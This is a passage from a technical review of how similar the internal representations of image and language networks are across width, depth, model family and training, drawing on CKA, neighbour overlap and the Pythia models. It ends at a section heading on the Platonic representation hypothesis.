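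Deleting the unit cut LLaDA's accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems from 83% to 0%, and the model just repeated words. Deleting the most active unit in Llama lowered its accuracy by four percentage points. Whatever makes layers highly similar can therefore still be useful.

Which layers are redundant depends on training. The later layers were redundant in Llama, and the early layers were redundant in LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words. Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in their training objective, and concluded that LLaDA's objective causes its layer pattern. DREAM-7B also fills in masked words, but its pattern was almost exactly the same as that of Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights were the starting point for its training.

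### How loss falls with depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, distinguish three ways that more layers could help a language model, even if most layers make small changes. Layers could build increasingly abstract features one after another. They could move the representation along a smooth path in small steps, as in the infinite-depth limit that Chizat studied. Or they could each make a rough attempt at much the same correction, so that their errors partly cancel.

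To tell these apart, the researchers measured the angle by which each layer turns a token's representation. In Pythia-410m, an openly available language model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90°. Most of the middle layers made much smaller turns, of similar size for 99.6% of tokens. The remaining 0.4%, usually the first tokens of documents, hardly changed in the middle layers. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer made a smaller turn, roughly in inverse proportion to the model's depth. If extra layers mainly added new levels of abstraction, we would expect simple tokens to stop changing early and the earlier layers to look the same in shallow and deep models.

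Layers that each make a modest update are not necessarily near-copies of one another, because small changes can add up. The researchers took 0.45 radians, or 26°, as a token's typical turn per middle layer, which leaves a cosine of 0.90 between neighbouring layers. If successive turns were unrelated, the cosine after ten layers would be about 0.90¹⁰, or 0.35.

Neighbouring updates pointed in largely unrelated directions, which counts against a smooth path. The two remaining explanations also predict different rates of improvement. Near the best possible output, loss grows with the square of the error. If each of ℓ layers contributes an independent error of size 1/ℓ, the total error is about √ℓ · 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ. On a smooth path, a well-trained layer makes an error of about 1/ℓ², so the total error is about √ℓ · 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^1.5, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³. Small residual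 networks trained to imitate a deeper one matched the predictions in both cases.

Liu and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and the amount of data to about 200 results from the Chinchilla language models. The part of the loss that depends on depth fell as 1/ℓ^1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent, so doubling the depth would reduce that part by a little more than half. The exponent is much closer to 1 than to 3, which favours averaging. However, it comes from one model family and from a formula the researchers proposed without deriving. In the small networks, a smooth path also gave an exponent near 1 until training had converged.

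A follow-up by Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, makes the averaging explicit. Their small transformers had to find the two examples most similar to a new input and average their labels. Each layer makes its own prediction from the same examples, and the output is the average over layers. Let A be the average squared error of a single layer's prediction and C the average product of the errors of two different layers. Squaring the average error of ℓ layers gives ℓ terms of the first kind and ℓ(ℓ − 1) of the second, all divided by ℓ², so

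loss = C + (A − C)/ℓ.

With A = 1 and C = 0.2, the loss is 0.4 for 4 layers, 0.3 for 8 and 0.25 for 16, but it can never fall below 0.2 because adding layers removes only the errors that the layers don't share. In the experiments, A and C settled to constants as depth grew, which gave the 1/ℓ decline. This result supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it is important in real language models, because Peng and colleagues designed these networks so that their layers work in parallel.

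Language models must use their depth for more than averaging. Liu and colleagues repeated a known experiment on Pythia-12b, in which the model should complete a sentence about the Space Needle's location with "Seattle". They corrupted the landmark's name, then restored the original activations at one place at a time to see where this recovered the right answer. Two separate groups of layers mattered, an earlier one that seemed to retrieve information about the landmark and a later one that extracted the city. Such groups can perform different steps while the layers within each group do similar work. Adding layers would then mostly enlarge the groups, without adding new steps.

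## Do wide networks and deep networks learn the same things?

Image networks of different shapes learn broadly similar representations as long as they have no block structure. Nguyen and colleagues used the unbiased version of CKA to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another. Two runs of a 38-layer residual network of standard width, which has no block structure, matched layer by layer. The heatmap comparing the two runs looked almost the same as the heatmap comparing a single run with itself.

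The researchers also compared wide networks with deep ones of similar test accuracy. When the networks had no blocks, layers at the same proportional depth matched. For example, a layer a third of the way through the wide network resembled those about a third of the way through the deep one. These results are heatmaps without summary scores, so they show which layers match but only roughly how closely.

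In networks with a block, layers outside the block were still somewhat similar between runs, but layers inside it were very different from those of any other network, even one of the same design. This seems to contradict the finding that width makes networks more alike, because very wide networks are among the most likely to have a block.

### Why blocks differ between runs

Within one network, the layers of a block have a CKA near 1 because they share a dominant direction, which a small group of images produces. The same arithmetic pushes the score of two runs towards 0 if their dominant directions differ. Suppose that a layer in each of two networks has eleven components. Ten have a variance of 1 and are identical in both networks. The eleventh has a variance of 100 and is unrelated to anything in the other network. Then

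CKA = 10 / (100² + 10) = 0.001,

although the layers share ten of their eleven components. Without the dominant component, CKA would be 1.

Dominant directions in real networks can be almost this unrelated. Suppose images with blue backgrounds dominate one run and images with white backgrounds dominate another. If the two groups don't overlap, each makes up 1% of the test set, and all the images in a group have the same large activation, the squared correlation between the two directions is about 0.0001.

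Two blocks can therefore agree closely on most images and still have a very low similarity score. Comparing the runs again without either network's dominant images would test this directly. In their follow-up study, Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the heatmaps of single networks in this way, but not the similarity between runs. They did find that runs became more alike when they removed or weakened the block by penalising the first principal component, using Shake-Shake regularisation, or starting from a network already trained on other data. The last result is harder to interpret because runs that start from the same pretrained weights would resemble each other from the beginning.

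### Reconciling blocks with the width experiments

The studies that found opposite effects of width differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Measure | Layers compared | Training data | Scaling with width | Wider networks more alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | PWCCA | 128 filters of the last convolutional layer | CIFAR-10, reused | standard | yes |
| Kornblith and colleagues | linear CKA | corresponding layers of 8-layer networks | CIFAR-10, reused | standard | yes |
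| Vyas and colleagues | linear CKA | layers of residual networks, against the widest network | CIFAR-5M, one pass | μP | yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | unbiased linear CKA | all pairs of layers in residual networks | CIFAR-10, 300 passes | standard | not inside blocks |

The choice of measure can explain only part of the conflict. PWCCA's weights grow with a direction's standard deviation, while CKA's grow with the square of its variance, so PWCCA gives a dominant direction less weight. In the example above, plain CCA would be 0.91, and PWCCA would be at least 0.5 if each unit carried a single component. Morcos and colleagues could therefore have found high similarity even between networks with different dominant directions. But Kornblith and colleagues used linear CKA and still found that wide networks were more alike.

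Their scores approached 1, which would be impossible if each run had its own strong dominant direction. So their widest networks can't have had the kind of blocks that differ between runs. The lack of residual connections doesn't explain this, because Nguyen and colleagues also found blocks in wide networks without residual connections. Part of the reason may be that a network with only eight layers has little room for a long series of similar layers, but no experiment has isolated the effect of depth.

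The amount of training data is the best-tested part of the explanation. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on less of CIFAR-10, blocks appeared in smaller networks. This fits the agreement that Vyas and colleagues found in networks trained on 5 million images, 100 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. However, the experiment with less data examined the layers within each network, so we can only infer that its result applies to agreement between runs. Networks trained on less data may also have received fewer updates. If the researchers kept to 300 passes through the data, a network trained on 6% of the images received about 7,000 updates instead of 117,000.

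Reusing data can't explain why a block starts to form. In a 110-layer network, the first principal component became dominant after about 30 updates. By then, at 128 images per update, the network had seen only 3,840 images, less than a tenth of the first pass. Reuse might still affect whether the dominant direction lasts. But the μP networks of Vyas and colleagues developed similar last-layer structure at every width even after 20 passes through CIFAR-10, so moderate reuse doesn't necessarily prevent agreement across widths.

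The role of μP is unclear, because the main experiment by Vyas and colleagues combined it with a large dataset and a single pass over the data. A cleaner test would train the 38-layer network at ten times the standard width on CIFAR-10 with μP, keep everything else the same, and look for a block.

The theory of wide networks doesn't rule out blocks that differ between runs. Averaging over many units cancels deviations that are independent between units. But many units in the same run may share a strong response to blue backgrounds, and adding units would not cancel a shared response. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences between blocks to both the random starting weights and the batches of images each run receives. The batches affect all the units of a run together. Shared deviations would explain how width can make runs agree on most directions but not on the dominant ones, though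 this is a conjecture.

### Which layers correspond when depths differ?

A deeper network could keep the layers of a shallower one and add new ones after them. Layer 10 would then match layer 10. Alternatively, it could spread the same changes over more layers. In that case, layer a of a network with A layers would match layer b of a network with B layers when

a/A ≈ b/B.

The image networks fit the second pattern. Kornblith and colleagues described the new layers of a deeper network as effectively inserted between the old ones, and Nguyen and colleagues found that layers in wide and deep networks matched by proportional depth. The choice of measure matters, because Kornblith and colleagues found no meaningful correspondence between different architectures with the other measures they tried.

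Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested the idea on two Qwen 2.5 language models, a smaller one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers and a larger one with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's, then measured the length of the error relative to the length of the true activations. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model.

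Instead, the errors were lowest along the diagonal of the heatmap. For example, the best predictor of a layer halfway through the larger model was a layer about halfway through the smaller one. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the larger model is more likely a stretched-out version of the smaller one than a model that does entirely new computation.

This is good evidence about where the layers correspond, but weaker evidence that the larger model computes nothing new. A diagonal shows which prediction is best, but even the best prediction can miss new information. That information could lie in directions that contribute little to the length of the activations, and so little to the error. The two models also differ in both width and depth. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

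Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measured neighbour overlap with k = 10 on 2,048 web passages, for which the overlap expected by chance is about 0.005. In one example, layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B shared seven of a passage's ten nearest neighbours. Llama's layer 30 shared none of the passage's ten nearest neighbours with Llama's layer 10, but shared six with Gemma's layer 40. Both models had therefore rearranged the passages in similar ways between the earlier and later layers.

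For every pair of models, similarity was higher near the diagonal than away from it. But Wolfram and Schein's statistical test defines the diagonal loosely. It pairs layer j of the shallower model with every layer from j to j + (n − m) of the deeper one, where the deeper model has n layers and the shallower has m. For models with 80 and 32 layers, this band is 49 layers wide. It includes matching by position from the input, matching by position from the output, and everything between, so the test can't distinguish proportional matching from these alternatives. The evidence for proportional matching comes from plots of each layer's closest counterpart, which was never far from the proportional position in any pair of models.

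Some pairs of models depart from strict proportionality. The early layers of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B corresponded almost one to one with those of the 32-layer Mistral-7B. A match at layer 15 in both, for example, would be 19% of the way through the Llama model but 47% of the way through the Mistral model. The Llama model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in the Mistral model, and the last layers were so similar to one another that it was unclear which matched which. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of any size need a certain number of layers to parse their input, while the more abstract processing in the middle can be done in fewer layers.

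In the Pythia models that Liu and colleagues studied, each middle layer changed the hidden representations less as depth grew, while the first and last layers made similarly large changes at every depth. The first and last layers of a language model may therefore do the same work at any depth, while adding layers mainly divides the middle layers' work among more of them.

A layer in one network can also correspond to several layers in another. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reconstruct every layer of one language model from a weighted mixture of another's layers, for 42 ordered pairs drawn from seven models. Most of the weight lay near the line of equal proportional depth, but each reconstruction drew on a band of neighbouring layers. When the models differed in depth,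 the line tended to bulge in the middle, and it was less clear in pairs that included a Gemma model.

To see whether the mixtures helped, Sudakov and colleagues trained a version that used only the single layer at the same proportional depth. They measured how often a reconstructed activation was closer to the correct prompt's activation than to that of any other prompt. For models of comparable size, this happened 73% of the time with single layers and 83% with learned mixtures. For reconstructing a larger model from a smaller one, the figures were 69% and 81%. The improvement does not prove that the content of each layer is spread over several layers of the other model, because mixtures could also help by averaging out noise or by compensating for the method's use of one feature map for all layers.

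### What do deeper language models do with their extra layers?

Csordás and colleagues also looked for new computation within individual models, mainly Llama-3.1-70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' updates changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on those updates, and even less on how the model processed future tokens. However, it affected the current token's prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The later layers therefore appear to refine the current prediction, mostly independently of one another, without producing intermediate results for further use.

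If models used depth to solve problems in successive steps, they should rely more on later layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no such shift for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required combining more facts. The pattern was different in Qwen 3 32B, where the layers seemed to collect information separately until about layer 40 and then combine it.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar methods to Qwen 2.5 models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. One of their measures finds the layer at which updates switch, on average, from opposing the current direction of the residual stream to reinforcing it. They treat the layers up to this point as the model's effective depth. On school mathematics problems, the models tuned to follow instructions gave these results:

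| Parameters | Layers | Effective depth | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 32 | 0.69 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 | 0.73 |

Deeper models had more effective layers, but the share of layers that were effective stayed about the same. The first two models have the same number of layers, though one is wider and much larger, and the switch occurs at the same layer in both. On two other sets of questions, the layer where the switch occurs differed by only one between the two models.

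These figures depend on the measure. Two other measures, based on how early the final prediction can be read from the residual stream, put the transition later and gave a slightly higher share for larger models. They were also unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, one of these measures put the transition at layer 1 on school mathematics but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two datasets.

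Training may also affect how models use their depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a relational reasoning task. When fine-tuning did not have to preserve general language ability, the models used more layers to combine information on harder problems and reached plausible answers in earlier layers on easy ones. The evidence was weaker when training was more constrained. So the fixed use of depth in ordinary language models isn't necessarily a limit of the transformer design.

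The additional layers can still help. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark performance across 132 openly available language models, even after accounting for width. Deeper models can improve by refining the same kinds of computation, as the averaging explanation of depth also predicts.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Wide and deep networks with similar representations and equal accuracy can still make different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues trained 200 residual networks with 62 layers and standard width, and another 200 with 14 layers and double width. On CIFAR-10, their average accuracies were 94.09% and 94.08%, a statistically insignificant difference. The researchers then took 100 networks of each kind and calculated what share of them classified each test image correctly.

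Some differences in these shares would arise by chance. For an image that half of all networks get right, the shares in two groups of 100 networks with the same architecture would typically differ by about 7 percentage points. The researchers measured this variation by comparing such groups, and found that the differences between wide and deep networks were substantially larger. In general, the more similar two architectures were, the more similar their predictions.

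This can be true even when the hidden layers are similar. CKA summarises how thousands of images are arranged, so a small shift can move one image across the boundary between two classes while hardly changing the CKA score.

On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues enlarged only the third stage of a standard 50-layer network. In one version they increased that stage from 6 groups of layers to 17, which brought the network to 83 layers, and in the other they made the stage 2.8 times as wide. Overall accuracy was 78.00% for the deep version and 77.97% for the wide one. Their accuracy differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, while chance alone would produce about 50 such differences at the 5% threshold.

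| Group of classes | Number of classes | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures and geological formations | 68 | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| Consumer goods | 62 | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Dogs | 118 | 81.6% | 81.6% |

Wide networks were slightly better at classes that resemble scenes, such as seashores, libraries and bookshops, and deep networks were slightly better at consumer goods. Both differences are tiny, at 0.3 percentage points. The standard ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so that is about ten images out of 3,400 for scenes and nine out of 3,100 for consumer goods. The researchers chose these groups using one set of networks and measured the differences on another, which guards against picking out chance results. For consumer goods, the difference was 0.4 points in the first set and 0.3 in the second.

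An image's class explained only 11% of the variance in the differences between wide and deep networks on individual images. Most of the disagreement was therefore about particular images rather than whole classes that one shape recognised better. The significance tests account for random variation between trained networks, but not for the choice of images. They are evidence that newly trained networks would differ in the same way on these photographs, but a difference of ten images might not carry over to a new set of scenes.

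## In language models, how much do family, width and depth each matter?

Nguyen and colleagues could change an image network's width or depth without changing its design or training data. Training language models is far more expensive, so most researchers compare models that others have already released. These differ in design, training data, objective and size all at once. The clearest pattern is that models from the same family resemble each other more than models from different families do.

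### Similar representations, different neurons

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, compared ten early language models from the ELMo, GPT, BERT and XLNet families, with between 3 and 24 layers. Two of the three ELMo models were recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and update an internal state as they go. The other eight models were transformers. In training, GPT models predict the next word, ELMo models predict words from both directions, BERT fills in masked words, and XLNet predicts the words of a sentence in a shuffled order.

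The researchers ran all the models on the same newspaper sentences and compared every pair of layers using several similarity scores. One score measured how closely individual neurons matched, by finding the highest correlation between each neuron in one layer and any neuron in the other, then averaging these correlations. Another measured how well linear regression could predict each neuron from all the neurons in the other layer. The remaining scores, including linear CKA and PWCCA, compared whole layers.

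Matching individual neurons showed similarity between layers of the same model but not between layers of different models. Similarity between different models was fairly high when measured with CKA and highest with the regression score. A neuron in BERT may therefore have no counterpart in GPT-2, even though a weighted sum of GPT-2's neurons comes close to it. Li, Yosinski and colleagues had already found this in image networks of the same design, and these results extend it to models of different designs.

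Wu and colleagues found that language models of the same family were more similar than models of different families, whether they compared individual neurons or whole layers. The 12-layer BERT-base resembled the 24-layer BERT-large, and the smaller version of ELMo, a recurrent model, resembled the larger one. Chance probably explains little of this similarity, because the test sentences contain tens of thousands of words and the layers have only about 1,000 units. But they published heatmaps without summary scores, so it is hard to say how large the family effect is.

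They also found that early layers were more alike across families than late ones. They attributed this to early layers being close to the input, which is the same for every model. But Wolfram and Schein found that in their 24 newer models, middle and late layers matched across models about as well as early ones. The two studies used different models, inputs and measures, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

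### What do members of a family share?

Two models from the same family usually share a design, a training objective and much of their training data, any of which could make their representations similar. Wu and colleagues found that even untrained models from one family can resemble each other more than they resemble models from another family, so the design must account for some of the similarity.

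One of the ELMo models is a transformer trained with ELMo's two-way objective, so it helps separate the effect of architecture from that of the objective. Its layers resembled those of the recurrent ELMo models. They were also closer to GPT's layers than to those of BERT or XLNet, although all three are transformers. This suggests the objective matters a good deal, but the evidence comes from only one model.

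Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effects of data and task by training pairs of networks from scratch, including small language models. They varied how many training examples and how many tasks the two networks had in common. Similarity rose with both in nearly all the experiments, and rose most when both increased together. To change the task without changing the data, they made images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit, and gave the two networks different labels for the same images. The labels with more overlap were also more detailed, which weakens this comparison because the networks had more to represent. There were 8 and 10 classes when the tasks had nothing in common and 800 when they were identical.

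Models with the same family name may not come from separate training runs. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how six models arrange emotions relative to one another, and the highest correlation within its group of pairs, 0.919, was between Llama models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. But according to *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters share a parent model, so the similarity could be inherited.

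The same work on capitulation, a model's tendency to give in when a user objects, allows a rough comparison of family and size. For each model, the researchers found a direction in the activations for each of four kinds of objection and computed the cosines between these directions. The lowest cosine in each of five Qwen models was between 0.67 and 0.87. In Llama models it fell with size, from 0.51 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 3 billion and 0.25 at 8 billion, but even the highest Llama value was below the Qwen range.

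A family can also contain large differences between models of identical shape. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) scored how closely the distances between a model's hidden representations fit a branching tree. Changes in size within a family shifted this score by about 0.03 on average. On a set of programming problems, the mathematics and code versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model differed by 0.256. These two models have the same width and depth, so their further training must account for the gap. Each score describes the geometry of a single model, so two models with equal scores could still arrange the inputs quite differently.

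### Transformers and other designs

The best tests of a model's design hold the training data fixed. Pythia, a family of transformers, and Mamba, a family of state-space models, can be compared this way because both were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, and break text into the same tokens. A state-space model compresses the earlier text into a running state of fixed size instead of using attention.

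In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both, with 24,576 features per layer, and recorded when each feature was active over a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they then looked for the most strongly correlated Mamba feature in any layer.

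| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Another training run of Pythia | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

The first row shows how much disagreement comes from the autoencoders themselves. A new training run lowers the score by another 0.05, and changing the design as well lowers it by only 0.02 more. Individual neurons hardly matched.

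The design effect may be somewhat larger than 0.02. The Mamba model has 24 layers and the Pythia model 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match in Mamba as in the other Pythia run. The average also includes many simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark, which matched almost perfectly. Features for more complex patterns mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

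*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) studied larger models and found that a single direction dominates the variance of the residual stream in transformers, while Mamba models spread the variance more evenly. Attention seems to cause this concentration. In Jamba2, which combines attention and Mamba layers, the first principal component's share of the variance rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed.

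This difference matters for CKA, which depends heavily on the directions of greatest variance. Between Pythia and Mamba models of 1.4 billion parameters, the best CKA for each layer averaged 0.52 on general text and 0.78 on sets of sentences that all expressed one relation, such as a person's occupation. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that the two designs differ in their overall geometry but have similar geometry on particular topics. They found the same contrast after whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance over general text.

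Sample size could explain part of that contrast. The researchers used about 10,000 tokens of general text, but the dataset has at most about 1,000 facts for each relation. With 2,048 units of equal variance, the Gaussian formula gives a chance baseline of 0.17 for 10,000 inputs and 0.67 for 1,000. Whitening raises the baseline because it raises the effective dimension. The scores without whitening are less affected, since the dominant direction in Pythia keeps its effective dimension low.

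Two other results don't depend on CKA. Tokens had similar nearest neighbours in both designs at corresponding depths. When the researchers deleted the largest principal components, the accuracy of simple classifiers at identifying facts fell at about the same rate in both, so the transformer's dominant direction doesn't seem to hold an unusual amount of factual information.

Wolfram and Schein's 24 models also included a state-space model, Falcon Mamba, and a mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral, which sends each token through only a few of its parallel sub-networks. Both fit the general pattern of matching by depth. The study doesn't separately estimate how much either design lowers the similarity.

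Across model families in general, representations are moderately similar. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, including BERT-like models, GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. For each pair of models, they ranked the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was about 0.53, but it was near 0.10 when they counted only sentences among each other's closest 0.5%.

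They read this as much weaker agreement about fine distinctions, which seems to contradict Ben-Artzy and Schwartz. But correlations usually fall when the range of values is narrow. Suppose that the distances between close sentences vary a fifth as much as distances in general, and that the models' disagreement about a typical distance is the same everywhere. Selecting close sentences by one model's distances would then reduce a correlation of 0.53 to

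0.53 · 0.2 / √(1 − 0.53² + 0.53² · 0.2²) = 0.12.

The models could therefore agree about which sentences are close and still have a low correlation for exactly how close they are.

### What remains after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a narrower task, mostly changes the later layers. Wu and colleagues showed this by freezing half of BERT-base's 12 layers during fine-tuning. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, accuracy was 84.05% with no layers frozen, 84.00% with the first six frozen and 82.53% with the last six frozen.

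Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, fine-tuned three pretrained models on each of 12 language tasks and compared their layers by CKA, using the activations of the token from which the model makes its classification. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the layers formed two groups. The early layers resembled one another and the original model. The later layers also resembled one another, but not the early layers or any layer of the original model. In one 24-layer ALBERT model, the division came after about the tenth layer.

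As in image networks with a block structure, many of the similar layers could be removed with little loss of accuracy. Phang and colleagues removed the last four layers of a RoBERTa model trained to classify restaurant and business reviews, and without any further training, its accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.5%.

ELECTRA showed much less grouping, and usually lost accuracy quickly when the researchers removed even one or two layers. The versions of RoBERTa and ELECTRA in this experiment both have 12 layers and a width of 768, so neither depth nor width can explain the difference. Phang and colleagues suspect that the original training objective is the cause. RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words, whereas ELECTRA learned to detect words that another model had replaced.

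The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the inputs. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with a version tuned to follow instructions. The two had similar representations at every depth on web text, but their later layers differed much more on prompts that contained instructions.

### The Pythia models

Pythia is the most convenient family for studying size, because its developers kept more of the training the same across sizes than is usual. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes on the same data in the same order, with the same number of examples in each update. They also trained a second copy of each size on the data with near-duplicates removed.

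Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared the second copies, up to 6.9 billion parameters. To avoid inflated scores, they used unbiased CKA on 1,024 tokens at a time and averaged over 1,000 samples.

The layers of the 6.9B model formed three groups, made up of the first three layers, the last layer, and everything between, and layers were similar only within a group. Brown and colleagues connect the large middle group with a 2021 finding by Raghu and colleagues that layers are more uniform in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, than in convolutional residual networks. Brown and colleagues suggest that this uniformity is typical of transformers in general, though they tested only transformers.

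The early layers were similar across model sizes, perhaps because every model must first join word pieces into words. The middle layers of the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models were also highly similar to one another, but those of the 2.8B model had low similarity to all three. The 2.8B model's first group also contained two layers instead of three.

Brown and colleagues note that the 2.8B model has unusually small attention heads, the parallel units that determine which earlier tokens the model uses. Its heads have a dimension of 80, compared with 128 or 256 in the other three. But Pythia's three smallest models have heads of only 64. If small heads were the cause, the 410M model's representations should also differ from those of the larger models, which would be easy to check.

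The exception might also come from this one training run or from the measure, since a dominant direction found only in the 2.8B model would lower its CKA with the others. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz report high similarity across sizes using neighbour overlap on Pythia and Mamba models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, which makes this explanation more plausible.

### Width and depth grow together

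The Pythia models also illustrate why released families say little about width and depth separately.

| Pythia model | Layers | Width | Dimension of each head | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 64 | 10.0 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 64 | 6.0 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 64 | 3.0 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 256 | 3.0 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 128 | 2.0 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 80 | 1.6 |
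| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 128 | 1.2 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 128 | 1.2 |

From the smallest model to the largest, width grows tenfold and depth sixfold. Suppose that similarity s depends on width D and depth L as

s = a + b · log D + c · log L.

If a family's depth grows as a fixed power of its width, so that log L = k · log D plus a constant, this becomes

s = constant + (b + kc) · log D.

The data then determine only the sum b + kc, so a rise in similarity could come from width, depth, or any mixture of the two. The problem is less severe for Pythia because its sizes don't follow an exact rule, but the correlation between log D and log L over its eight models is still 0.87. That makes estimates of b and c about twice as uncertain as they would be if width and depth were unrelated, and having only eight models adds to the uncertainty.

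Some pairs of models avoid the problem because they differ in width or depth but not both. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, but the second is twice as wide. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width, but the first has 16 layers and the second has 24.

In these pairs, neither equal depth nor closeness in size guarantees similarity. The middle layers of the 6.9B model differ from those of the 2.8B model, which has the same depth, but match those of the 1B model well, though it has half the layers and half the width. Brown and colleagues also found that the layers within a model became more alike as size increased from 70M to 1B. Extra depth can't explain the increase in similarity between the 410M and 1B models, because the 1B model has eight fewer layers.

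The pairs can't isolate the effect of width or depth, because other things change as well. Between 410M and 1.4B, the heads double in dimension and the learning rate falls by a third. The number of parameters outside the word embeddings also quadruples. In Pythia, this number is very close to

P = 12 · L · D²,

so changing the width at a fixed depth always changes the number of parameters, and usually how well the model predicts text. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that better prediction could itself explain the growing similarity between layers. Holding P fixed doesn't solve the problem, since a model half as wide then needs four times as many layers. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) makes this point about its own comparison of transformers with matched parameter counts, which tests whole configurations and not the separate effect of depth.

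Comparing the 410M model with the 1.4B model measures how similar those two are, but not whether wide models are more similar to each other than narrow ones are. Testing that requires at least two training runs at each size. Researchers could use Pythia's two copies of each model as a rough substitute, comparing the 410M copies with each other and then the 1.4B copies. But the copies trained on slightly different data, and any that started from the same random weights would be similar partly for that reason.

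### Changing one dimension at a time

The cleanest evidence comes from small models trained for the purpose. To test depth, *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trained transformers with different numbers of layers on the same synthetic data, for which a known method gives exact predictions in a fixed series of steps. The pattern of similarity across layers stayed much the same at every depth but stretched to fill the available layers. For example, an 8-layer transformer followed the pattern of a 7-step calculation. Models with too few layers for the calculation make worse predictions. The stretching agrees with the proportional matching between larger language models, although the result is a comparison of curves, without an effect size.

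*Everyone Was Right* (2026) trained small models of different widths on artificial languages and split each representation into a part specific to an individual item and a part common to its class. Two runs on the same language typically differed by 0.70 in the item part and 0.73 in the class part at a width of 8, but by only 0.16 and 0.15 at a width of 32. Greater width therefore made runs agree much more closely, and it also increases agreement in image networks.

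Both widths are tiny compared with those of real language models, and the effect probably shrinks as models grow. The averaging formula, CKA ≈ 1/(1 + r/N), gives a rough estimate of the effect of doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048, as between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. If r, the noise of a single unit, is 1,000, CKA between runs would rise from 0.51 to 0.67. If r is 100, it would rise only from 0.91 to 0.95. The smaller rise seems more likely for transformers, because r depends on the effective dimension and one direction holds so much of their variance. To test this and the effect of depth together, researchers would need at least eight models trained on the same data, with two runs for each combination of two widths and two depths.

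## Do larger models converge on a shared internal structure?

Small networks of the same design, trained on the same data, learn more similar representations when they are wider. The much broader Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks with different designs, training objectives and even kinds of data are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and captions are shadows of the same world, so a model trained only on images and a model trained only on text should come to represent the same things as similar.

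### What the models would converge on

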